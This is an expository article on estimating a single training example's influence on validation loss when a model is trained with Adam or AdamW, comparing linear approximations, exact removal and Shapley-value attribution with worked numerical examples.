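# Linear approximations of a training example's effect under Adam, and how to check them

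## Adam's update and what "the effect of one example" can mean

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. People do it mostly for practical reasons. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mentions diagnosing failures, pruning contaminated data and reducing bias at its source. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) also want fair payment for the people whose work a model learned from. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, because the examples that have mattered most to a model so far need not be the right ones to train it on next.

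The methods that need little compute estimate a training example's effect by multiplying gradients together. This works for plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, and for these the same calculation does not correctly describe what the training step did.

### The score for plain gradient descent

A network's parameters, written $\theta$, are a list of adjustable numbers. A loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$. The gradient of the loss is a list giving, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

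Training repeats one small operation many times. It takes a batch of $B$ examples, computes the gradient of the loss on each one (the per-example gradient $g_i$), averages them, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. The method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because the batches are random samples of the data.

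Now take some other example whose loss needs explaining, such as a question the model gets wrong or a passage of held-out text. The gradient of its loss is the validation gradient, $g_{\text{val}}$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how far that loss moved during the step. Over a short distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so its change is about slope times distance. With many parameters, one multiplies each slope by the distance its parameter moved and adds up the results, which is a dot product:

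$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_t, z_{\text{val}}) \approx g_{\text{val}} \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

The error shrinks with the square of the step length. Substituting the SGD step gives

$$\text{drop in validation loss} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\eta}{B}\; g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one training example and does not depend on the other examples in the batch. The terms add up to the whole estimated drop. A score with these two properties is additive. Under Adam, the score is no longer additive.

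Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced this score in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They summed it over every step that used a given example and called the total TracIn. Wang and colleagues derived the same dot product from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and called their version In-Run Data Shapley. TracIn counts a fall in loss as positive, whereas In-Run Data Shapley counts the change in loss, so a helpful example gets a negative score. TracIn also writes out the divisor $B$, which In-Run Data Shapley folds into the learning rate. The scores below follow TracIn on both points.

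The Taylor expansion is a fairly good approximation for a single step. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues compared the predicted and actual change in loss for each update and found a correlation of 0.978. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the relative error was generally below 10%. The expansion requires only that the step be short, whatever update rule produced it. Substituting the SGD step into the expansion is what makes the score specific to SGD.

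Pruthi and colleagues wrote that the formula should change for Adam. Wang and colleagues kept SGD as a stand-in for Adam, saying it had worked in their experiments. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still assumes SGD when it splits a batch's update into one piece per example.

### Adam and AdamW

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) replaces the raw batch gradient with a ratio of two running averages. Below, $g_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$, counting from 1, and every operation acts on each parameter separately.

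$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad\qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

The first moment $m$ is a running average of the gradient, often called momentum. The second moment $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The paper's defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The ratio $u_t$ is the normalised update. Multiplying it by the learning rate $\eta$ gives the effective step, the distance the parameter moves.

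The second line of equations is the bias correction, which is needed because both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) illustrates this with a constant gradient $b$. In that case $m_t = (1-\beta_1^t)\,b$ and $v_t = (1-\beta_2^t)\,b^2$, so dividing by the bracketed factors recovers $b$ and $b^2$ from the first step. With the default settings and no correction, $v_t$ would take on the order of a thousand steps to approach $b^2$. For positive $b$, the uncorrected ratio $m_1/\sqrt{v_1}$ at step one would be $0.1b / \sqrt{0.001\,b^2}$, or about 3.2, while the corrected ratio is 1.

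Kingma and Ba note that Adam's effective step rarely exceeds $\eta$ by much, and that multiplying every gradient by the same constant doesn't change the step when $\epsilon$ is negligible. This complicates attribution, because a large gradient produces a large movement only if it is large relative to the gradients that the same parameter has usually received.

AdamW adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of the parameters towards zero:

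$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

Software libraries used to shrink the parameters by adding $\lambda\theta_t$ to the gradient, a method called L2 regularisation. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this is equivalent to weight decay under SGD (after rescaling $\lambda$) but not under Adam, where the added term passes through both moments and parameters with large past gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW therefore applies the decay outside the ratio. (The original algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by the learning-rate schedule alone. The form above, with the full learning rate, is the one in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026.) This also helps attribution, because the decay at a given step depends only on $\theta_t$, so it is the same whichever examples are in the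 batch and cancels when two versions of that step are compared.

Adam's memory sits in $m$, $v$ and the step count $t$. Splitting the corrected first moment shows what the memory in $m$ does:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\, m_{t-1} + \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\, g_t$$

The first piece, divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon$, is the history term. It would move the parameters even if the current batch's gradient were zero, and late in training it has nine-tenths of the weight in the average. A history term does not by itself break additivity in the current batch, since SGD with momentum also has one and its update is still a fixed vector plus a term linear in $g_t$.

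Adam's denominator prevents the step from splitting cleanly into one part per example. The denominator contains the square root of $\hat v_t$, which depends on the square of the current gradient $g_t$, so the update is a nonlinear function of $g_t$. Since $g_t$ is an average over the batch, its square contains products of different examples' gradients. Each example therefore changes the scale applied to all the others and to the history term. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, says that its own fixed scaling cannot reproduce the complete Adam trajectory, because the moments keep updating and the first moment carries history.

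### Four things "exact" can refer to

Researchers who propose an approximate score usually compare it with an exact quantity. Under Adam, there are at least four exact quantities they could use, and these can differ greatly. For the three that concern a single update, we hold the optimiser's state before the step fixed and write $u(g)$ for the normalised update that a batch gradient $g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i g_i$ would produce.

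The *solo update* is $u(g_i)$, the update that would result if example $i$ were the whole batch. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes it by passing each example's gradient through Adam's rule with the moments from before the step. The slow "Adam-Direct" baseline in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also computes it, applying an independent Adam update for every example. Each solo update contains a full history term, so adding up the solo updates of a 32-example batch counts the momentum 32 times. The sum also doesn't describe the step actually taken, which used all 32 examples together.

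*In-batch removal* is the difference

$$u(g) - u\!\left(g - \tfrac{1}{B}\, g_i\right)$$

which takes the example's share out of the batch gradient and keeps the divisor $B$. Keeping the divisor matters. If one averages over the remaining $B-1$ examples instead, the gradient changes by $(g_i - g)/(B-1)$, which measures how the example differs from the batch average and vanishes for a perfectly typical one. Removal gets rid of most of the history term by subtraction. A little survives, because the denominator under the momentum changes as well.

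The *exact derivative* gives the example an adjustable weight $w$, equal to 1 in the real run:

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}\, u\!\left(g + \tfrac{w-1}{B}\, g_i\right)\right|_{w=1}$$

The derivative of the update with respect to the example's weight $w$ is the rate at which the update responds to a small change in that weight. Deng and colleagues use the same device with the scale reversed, so that 0 is the real run and 1 removes the example. The derivative is linear in $g_i$ by construction. Removing the example takes $w$ from 1 to 0, so the resulting change in the update also depends on any curvature between those values.

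All three are vectors of parameter changes. To convert them into changes in validation loss, one can take the dot product with $g_{\text{val}}$, which is approximate, or evaluate the loss at both sets of parameters, which is exact. For the derivative, the dot product is also exact if $g_{\text{val}}$ is computed at the updated parameters. A score can therefore closely approximate an exact update but not the exact change in loss.

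The fourth quantity concerns the whole run. *Trajectory-specific leave-one-out*, or TSLOO, is the change in final loss when one replays training with an example missing from a single step and everything else equal, including the order of the batches:

$$\text{TSLOO} = \ell(\theta'_T, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{val}})$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the real final model and $\theta'_T$ the replayed one. A positive value means that leaving the example out raised the loss, so the example had helped. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) gave this definition for SGD in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, crediting the idea to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019). Deng and colleagues extended it to AdamW. TSLOO is narrower than ordinary leave-one-out, which deletes an example from the dataset and trains again. Two identical copies of a document can have different TSLOO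 values if one is used early in training and the other late.

Under plain gradient descent, the first three differ only by a known factor, so there was little reason to separate them. The update is the batch gradient itself, so removal and derivative both equal $g_i/B$ and the solo update equals $g_i$.

Adam's first step shows how far they can come apart. At $t=1$ the corrected moments are $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so with $\epsilon$ ignored the normalised update is just the sign of the gradient. Take one parameter and a batch of two, with per-example gradients of 3 and −1. The average is 1 and the update is +1. The rest follows from the definitions:

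| Per-example gradient | Solo update | In-batch removal | Exact derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first example flips the sign of the average, which changes the update by 2, but slightly changing the example's weight doesn't change the update. All these numbers are exact, and no single score could match every column.

Suppose the second gradient is +1 instead of −1. The average is then 2, and removing the first example leaves an average of 0.5. The update is +1 either way, so in-batch removal is zero and the parameter ends up in the same place, but the stored moments differ. If the next batch has a gradient of 1, the second normalised update under the default settings is 0.932 in the real run and 0.965 without the example. The example therefore affects training in a way that can't be detected from the parameters right after its own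 step, and TSLOO will generally be nonzero. This is a good reason to treat the parameters and both moments as one joint state, as *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) does.

### Two examples that change places

The first step is an extreme case. Later in training the one-step quantities tend to agree better with one another, and yet all of them can contradict the gradient descent score. Two parameters are enough to see it. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic only applies the equations above.)

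Suppose training has run long enough for the bias corrections to be practically 1. The first parameter has had large gradients, with $v_{t-1} = 100$, so its typical gradient is about 10. The second has had small gradients, with $v_{t-1} = 0.01$, so its typical gradient is about 0.1. Momentum is zero for now. The batch holds two examples, A with gradient $(5,\ 0)$ and B with gradient $(0,\ 0.2)$, and the validation gradient is $(1,\ 1)$.

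Under gradient descent A scores $\frac{\eta}{2}\times 5$ and B scores $\frac{\eta}{2}\times 0.2$. A looks 25 times as helpful.

Adam receives the batch gradient $(2.5,\ 0.1)$ and forms the first moment $(0.25,\ 0.01)$. The square roots of the new second moments are about 9.995 and 0.1. The normalised update is therefore $(0.025,\ 0.1)$, and the larger part of the movement is in the parameter that only B touches. In units of the learning rate, after a dot product with the validation gradient:

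| Quantity | Example A | Example B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent score | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Adam, solo update | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Adam, in-batch removal | 0.0250 | 0.1000 |
| Adam, exact derivative | 0.0250 | 0.0999 |

By every Adam measure, B is about four times as helpful as A. Only the order within a row can be compared with the first row, because SGD and Adam use very different learning rates. A's gradient is large, but it is on a parameter where large gradients are common, and Adam divides it by 10. B's gradient is small, but Adam divides it by 0.1. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the two divisors, here 100, exceeds the ratio of the two gradients, here 25.

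Momentum complicates the solo row most. If the optimiser has a first moment of $(1,\ 0.05)$ before the step, the solo figures become 0.59 for A and 0.74 for B. Most of each figure now comes from earlier gradients that neither example contributed to, and B's figure is only about a quarter larger than A's, where before it was four times as large. The in-batch removal figures hardly change.

The example does not depend on having only two parameters. *OptiSelect* (2026) generalises the point to other optimisers, each of which induces its own geometry for measuring influence. Ding and colleagues found almost no correlation between the values of the same training examples under SGD and under Adam.

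## Making the Adam update linear in an example's gradient

The denominator is the only part of Adam's update that prevents it from splitting into one part per example. Differentiating the whole update gives a linear approximation that keeps the denominator's response to the current gradient, but only to first order. A cruder approximation holds the denominator fixed and ignores that response. Most scores computed for large models hold the denominator fixed, including one whose derivation starts with a Taylor expansion of it.

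### One coordinate as a function of the batch gradient

Adam treats each parameter separately, so it is enough to study one. If the optimiser's state before the step is fixed, the normalised update depends on a single number, the batch gradient $g$:

$$u(g) = \frac{a + b\,g}{\sqrt{c + k\,g^2}+\epsilon}$$

$$a = \frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad b = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_2 v_{t-1}}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad k = \frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

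$a$ and $c$ contain the history, and $b$ and $k$ are the weights on the current gradient and its square. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a paper on training a student model from a teacher, writes Adam's step in the same form. When the gradient is small, the denominator is almost constant and $u$ is close to a straight line. When the gradient is very large, the denominator grows in proportion to it and $u$ levels off at $b/\sqrt{k}$.

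We illustrate each formula with a running example. The inputs are invented, and we calculated the results from Adam's equations rather than taking them from the papers. Let $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and let the moments before the step be $m_{t-1} = 0.02$ and $v_{t-1} = 0.01$, so that a typical gradient for this parameter is about 0.1. We ignore $\epsilon$ and the bias corrections. The batch holds four examples with gradients 0.30, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.10. We compare Adam's default $\beta_2$ of 0.999 with 0.95, which Deng and colleagues used for their small image classifiers.

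The new first moment is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.028$. The squared batch gradient equals the old second moment, so the second moment stays at 0.01 for either $\beta_2$, and the normalised update is 0.28.

In-batch removal of the first example subtracts its share, $0.30/4 = 0.075$, from the batch gradient, which leaves a batch gradient of 0.025 and a first moment of 0.0205. The second moment falls to 0.009991 if $\beta_2$ is 0.999 and to 0.009531 if it is 0.95. The update without the example is then 0.2051 or 0.2100, so removal changes the update by 0.0749 or 0.0700, respectively. A linear score for this example should come close to these numbers.

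### The exact derivative

Write $s = \sqrt{c + k g^2}$ for the square root of the new second moment. A small increase $dg$ in the batch gradient raises the numerator by $b\,dg$ and the denominator by $(k g/s)\,dg$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dg} = \frac{b}{s+\epsilon} \;-\; \frac{k\,g\,(a+bg)}{s\,(s+\epsilon)^2}$$

The first-moment part, $b/(s+\epsilon)$, comes from the gradient's contribution to the running average in the numerator. The subtracted part corrects for the second moment, since a larger gradient also increases the number Adam divides by. This correction opposes the first-moment part when the gradient and the new first moment have the same sign, and adds to it when their signs differ.

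*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* derives the same two paths from gradient to parameter, as do Deng and colleagues for the removal of a single example. They make a small change to the gradient before Adam processes it. Earlier methods for SGD could shift the parameters directly, which is equivalent to removing the example under SGD but not under AdamW, where the example also affects the second moment.

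(Anyone implementing this should take the formula from Deng and colleagues' algorithm. Their displayed equation for the parameter change omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$, which the algorithm includes. The omission is more than a change of scale. In the running example it would make the correction 28% of the first-moment part for either $\beta_2$, when the right figures are 0.28% and 14%.)

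We find an example's effect by multiplying the slope by the example's share of the batch gradient, $g_i/B$. Each parameter has its own slope, so we do this separately for each parameter. All the examples in a batch share these slopes, so the result is linear in $g_i$ even though the slopes depend on the whole batch.

In the running example, the first-moment part is $0.1/0.1 = 1$ for both values of $\beta_2$. The correction is 0.0028 when $\beta_2$ is 0.999 and 0.14 when it is 0.95, so the slopes are 0.9972 and 0.86. Multiplying the slopes by the share of 0.075 gives 0.0748 and 0.0645.

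If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the derivative simplifies. Over a common denominator, the terms in $b k g^2$ cancel and leave

$$\frac{du}{dg} = \frac{b\,c - a\,k\,g}{s^3}$$

At Adam's first step there are no earlier gradients, so $a$ and $c$ are both zero, which makes the derivative zero too, as in the earlier batch of two.

The simplified form also shows that the slope can turn negative. If the momentum and the gradient have the same sign, the slope reaches zero at $g = bc/(ak)$, and beyond that point a larger gradient makes Adam's step shorter. In the running example, this threshold is a batch gradient of about 1.06 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95, roughly ten times the typical size for the parameter, and 55.5 when $\beta_2$ is 0.999, the default. A sudden spike could plausibly exceed the threshold at the lower setting but would hardly ever do so at the default. When a spike does exceed it, an example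 whose gradient has the same sign as the spike reduces the movement in that parameter.

The derivative is exact for a very small change in an example's weight, but removal is not a very small change. For a gradient change $\xi$, *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* gives the exact changes in the stored moments:

$$\delta m = (1-\beta_1)\,\xi, \qquad \delta v = 2(1-\beta_2)\,g\,\xi + (1-\beta_2)\,\xi^2$$

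The change in the first moment is exactly linear in $\xi$, but the change in the second moment also has a squared term, which the derivative leaves out. Removing the first example means $\xi = -0.075$. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the linear term is −0.00075 and the squared term is +0.00028, so the second moment falls by 0.00047. The derivative overstates this fall by 60% and so subtracts too much for the second moment. This is the main reason it gives 0.0645 when the true change is 0.0700.

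The slope of the Adam update with respect to the batch gradient is 0.997 at a gradient of 0.025, without the example, and 0.860 at 0.10, with the example. Removing the example moves the gradient across this whole interval, so the effect per unit of gradient is the average slope, 0.934. This is the slope of the secant, the straight line through the two points on the curve. The derivative at one end is the slope of the tangent there. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* uses the largest possible secant slope to bound how far two Adam updates can differ, because a tangent alone can't bound a finite change.

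A second derivative recovers most of the gap. Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{d^2u}{dg^2} = -\frac{a\,k}{s^3} - \frac{3\,k\,g\,(bc - akg)}{s^5}$$

which is −2.19 here when $\beta_2$ is 0.95. Half of $2.19 \times 0.075^2$ is 0.0062, and adding it to 0.0645 gives 0.0707, against the true 0.0700. The resulting score is no longer linear in the example's gradient, however, since the example's share now enters as a square. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* gives a general version with $\epsilon$ included, but in the term for the second derivative with respect to $v$ the printed formula has $s^2$ in the denominator where differentiation gives $s^3$.

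### Freezing the denominator

The simpler method replaces the new second moment with one from before the step. Write $\hat v_{t-1}$ for the previous step's bias-corrected second moment. The update becomes

$$u(g) \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon}}_{\text{history term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{g}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon}}_{\text{linear in the batch gradient}}$$

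This is the frozen-denominator approximation. Nothing in the history term depends on the current batch. Since $g$ is the average of the per-example gradients, the other term splits into one piece per example. Multiplying by the learning rate and taking the dot product with the validation gradient gives the linear score of example $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}\;\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

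Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient descent score with each parameter's contribution divided by the usual size of that parameter's gradients.

*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) uses this approximation to select and weight data for fine-tuning. It argues that the denominator changes little from one step to the next during fine-tuning because accumulated history dominates the second moment. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same form for pretraining.

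In the running example, the frozen score is $0.1 \times 0.075 / 0.1 = 0.0750$. It is the same for both values of $\beta_2$ because $\beta_2$ affects it only through the stored second moment, which the example sets to 0.01 in both cases.

| Change in the normalised update due to the first example | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-batch removal | 0.0749 | 0.0700 |
| Exact derivative | 0.0748 | 0.0645 |
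| Frozen denominator | 0.0750 | 0.0750 |

With the default $\beta_2$, both approximations are within 0.2% of the effect of actually removing the example. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, freezing the denominator gives a value 7% too high, and the derivative gives one 8% too low. Removing the example makes the denominator slightly smaller, which enlarges the remaining numerator, and the frozen score leaves out this rescaling. The resulting error comes mainly from old momentum, which makes up 0.018 of the remaining 0.0205.

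The derivative is a better approximation than freezing when the removed example contributes little to the average gradient. In this batch of four, the removed example supplies three-quarters of it. Suppose instead that the batch holds 400 examples, a hundred of each kind. The average is still 0.10, but removing one example with a gradient of 0.30 now takes out only 0.00075. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, the derivative is then within 0.1% of exact removal, while freezing is 16% too high. A larger batch brings exact removal closer to the derivative, but the slopes stay at 1 for freezing and 0.86 for the derivative as long as the batch gradient and the stored moments stay the same. The frozen slope gets closer to the true one only if the second moment responds less to the current gradient, as it does with the default $\beta_2$.

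The papers differ on which second moment to freeze. *SAFE-DRIFT* suggests averaging the bias-corrected second moments over a warm-up phase, which gives one set of scales for the whole selection. *OptiSelect* treats a reference value of the current second moment, $\hat v_t$, as a constant. In the running example $\hat v_t$ and $\hat v_{t-1}$ are equal, so freezing either one gives the same scores. If the batch gradient had been 0.30, $\hat v_t$ would have been 0.014 at the lower $\beta_2$, and freezing it instead of $\hat v_{t-1}$ would have made this parameter's contribution to every score about 15% smaller.

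Another option is to freeze the second moment at its decayed history, $c$, leaving out the current gradient's square. This is equivalent to taking the tangent to Adam's update at zero gradient, because the correction in the exact derivative contains a factor $g$ and vanishes there, leaving a slope of $b/(\sqrt{c}+\epsilon)$. The exact derivative uses the tangent at the batch's actual gradient. In the running example, freezing at $c$ gives 0.0769 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95, slightly further from removal than freezing at $\hat v_{t-1}$.

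Some scores also drop the factor $(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1^t)$. *OptiSelect*, for example, sets it to one by convention. This doesn't change how the dot product alone ranks examples within a single step, because the factor is the same for all of them. But when scores are summed over a run, dropping the factor gives early steps too little weight relative to late ones. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, the factor falls from 1 at the first step to 0.15 at the tenth and 0.11 at the twentieth, and then settles at 0.1. Dropping it can also change a ranking that combines the dot product with another term. *OptiSelect* subtracts a penalty for resembling examples already chosen, and notes that rescaling multiplies this penalty by the square of the factor but the dot product only by the factor itself.

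The history term adds the same number to every example's finished score, so it can be dropped without changing their order. *OptiSelect* points out that it generally can't be dropped while it is still inside a nonlinear function. The paper also says that a scoring rule can be exactly additive without being an exact attribution of the full optimiser's update. The linear scores and the frozen history term add up exactly to the frozen update, which may still differ from Adam's real update.

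### The Taylor expansion of Ding and colleagues

Ding and colleagues derive their formula by a longer route than freezing. They replace the batch-average gradient with the gradient of one training example, $g_i$, so they approximate the solo update. In the notation above, their corrected first moment is $a + b\,g_i$.

For the second moment they treat the example as a small addition to the previous value:

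$$\hat v_t \approx \hat v_{t-1} + k\,g_i^2$$

This leaves out the decay of the old moment. The exact relation is

$$\hat v_t = \hat v_{t-1} + k\,(g_i^2 - \hat v_{t-1})$$

so the second moment rises only when the gradient is larger than usual and falls when it is smaller. In the approximate version it can never fall. For a gradient of exactly typical size the true change is zero, while the approximation still adds $k g_i^2$.

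Next they expand the inverse of the denominator around the previous second moment. Let $A = \sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon$. The function $1/(\sqrt{x}+\epsilon)$ has the derivative $-1/\big(2\sqrt{x}\,(\sqrt{x}+\epsilon)^2\big)$. They treat $\epsilon$ as negligible at this point, which turns the derivative at $\hat v_{t-1}$ into $-1/(2A^3)$. The first-order expansion is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{1}{A} - \frac{k\,g_i^2}{2A^3}$$

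The update is this expression times the first moment. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\left(\frac{1}{A} - \frac{k\,g_i^2}{2A^3}\right)(a + b\,g_i) \;=\; \frac{a}{A} \;+\; \frac{b\,g_i}{A} \;-\; \frac{a\,k\,g_i^2}{2A^3} \;-\; \frac{b\,k\,g_i^3}{2A^3}$$

They keep $a/A$ as the history term and $b\,g_i/A$ as the term linear in the example's gradient. They drop the terms in $g_i^2$ and $g_i^3$, calling them negligible when perturbations are small. The score is the negative of the learning rate times the dot product of the validation gradient with the sum of the two remaining terms. It has a minus sign because they count a fall in loss as negative.

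Only the two dropped terms contained the expansion's correction. The remaining formula, $(a + b\,g_i)/A$, is plain freezing: replacing $\hat v_t$ with $\hat v_{t-1}$ gives it directly. The missing decay and the shortcut with $\epsilon$ don't harm the formula, because they affected only the dropped terms. But the Taylor expansion doesn't make it more accurate than freezing either.

Keeping the decay would have changed the result slightly. The expansion would have added a part that does not depend on $g_i$, and with $\epsilon$ negligible, both surviving terms would have been multiplied by $1 + k/2$. Late in training, this factor is 1.025 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 1.0005 with the default $\beta_2$. The value of 1.025 is close to the factor of 1.026 gained by freezing at the decayed history instead of at $\hat v_{t-1}$.

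For the first example in the batch, with its gradient of 0.30, the terms come out as follows:

| Term or total | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History, $a/A$ | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Linear, $b\,g_i/A$ | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Dropped term in $g_i^2$ | −0.0008 | −0.0405 |
| Dropped term in $g_i^3$ | −0.0014 | −0.0675 |
| Frozen solo update (history plus linear) | 0.480 | 0.480 |
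| All four terms | 0.478 | 0.372 |
| Exact solo update | 0.478 | 0.406 |

The dropped terms make little difference with the default $\beta_2$, but with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ they come to more than a fifth of the frozen total. Keeping them would have cut the error by about half, from 0.074 too high to 0.034 too low. A higher power of the gradient doesn't guarantee a smaller term. Here the $g_i^3$ term is larger than the $g_i^2$ term because this example adds 0.03 to the first moment, while the old momentum adds only 0.018.

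The frozen solo update is 18% too high at the lower $\beta_2$, whereas the frozen score for removal was only 7% too high. The solo update puts the example's whole gradient of 0.30 into the second moment, while the real step puts in only the average of 0.10. Both approximations use the same linear term, and dividing 0.300 by the batch size of four gives the frozen removal score of 0.0750. The same linear term can therefore be accurate for one exact quantity and noticeably off for the other.

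To support dropping the terms, Ding and colleagues tracked the normalised update $u$ during training and found that its median soon settled at around 0.01. But a small $u$ doesn't ensure that the second moment changes little relative to its old value, which the expansion requires. In the running example, $u$ is 0.28 for both values of $\beta_2$, yet freezing misestimates the effect of removal by 0.0001 for one value and 0.0050 for the other.

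## Dividing one step's effect among the examples in a batch

Judging the frozen score requires a rule for dividing Adam's real update among the examples in a batch, because the real update does not split by example the way the frozen score does. In-batch removal is unsuitable because the effects of removing each example don't generally add up to the effect of the step. Shapley values do, and In-Run Data Shapley applies them to single training steps. Under Adam, the Shapley value leaves the history term out of every example's score, although the published Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley includes it.

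### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $W$ that assigns a number, the worth, to every group of players, or coalition. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the change in worth is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time:

$$\phi_i(W) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[W(S\cup\{i\}) - W(S)\Big]$$

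The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party, including the one with 2 seats, has a Shapley value of one third.

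Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the values sum to $W(N) - W(\emptyset)$, the worth of all the players together minus the worth with no players. Symmetry means that players whose marginal contributions are always equal get equal values. The null player axiom gives zero to any player who never changes the worth of a coalition. Additivity means that each player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in the two. (This concerns adding games, whereas the additive scores above add up over examples.)

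The null player axiom does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Giving every player an equal share of $W(N) - W(\emptyset)$ is additive, efficient and symmetric, but it also gives null players a share. Under Adam, the null player axiom rules out dividing the momentum equally among the examples in a batch.

Many texts state efficiency in a shorter form, in which the values sum to $W(N)$. *Advances in Value Theory* can use this form because it assumes that the empty coalition is worth zero. Wang and colleagues also use it, which is correct for SGD, but Adam requires the longer form, in which the values sum to $W(N) - W(\emptyset)$.

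### One game per training step

In In-Run Data Shapley the players are the examples in one batch. The worth of a subset $S$ is the fall in validation loss that the step would have produced if it had used only the examples in $S$:

$$W_t(S) = \ell(\theta_t, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell\big(\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S), z_{\text{val}}\big)$$

Under SGD, $\tilde\theta_{t+1}(S) = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in S} g_i$, where the divisor stays at $B$ however small the subset $S$ is. Wang and colleagues then add up the games for all the steps, so by additivity an example's value for the run is the sum of its values for the individual steps. An example outside a step's batch is a null player in that step's game, so its total comes only from the steps that used it.

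For the full dataset, the worths of the steps telescope to $\ell(\theta_0, z_{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{val}})$, the total fall in validation loss during training. Wang and colleagues describe the worth of a smaller set as the cumulative loss change if training had used only that set. This description is inexact because every step's game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached, so leaving an example out at step 5 doesn't change the game for step 6.

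Calculating the values exactly would be far too slow, because a batch of 32 examples has about 4.3 billion subsets, each requiring its own update and loss evaluation. The method is practical only because the first-order expansion of the loss makes the game very simple.

### A constant plus a sum

Suppose the worth of every subset has the form

$$W(S) = C + \sum_{j\in S} a_j$$

where $C$ is the same for all subsets and $a_j$ depends only on example $j$. For any $S$ that does not contain $i$,

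$$W(S\cup\{i\}) - W(S) = \Big(C + a_i + \sum_{j\in S} a_j\Big) - \Big(C + \sum_{j\in S} a_j\Big) = a_i$$

Every marginal contribution of example $i$ is therefore $a_i$, so their average $\phi_i$ is also $a_i$. The constant $C$ is the worth of the empty batch and is not part of any example's value. The values sum to $W(N) - C$, as efficiency requires.

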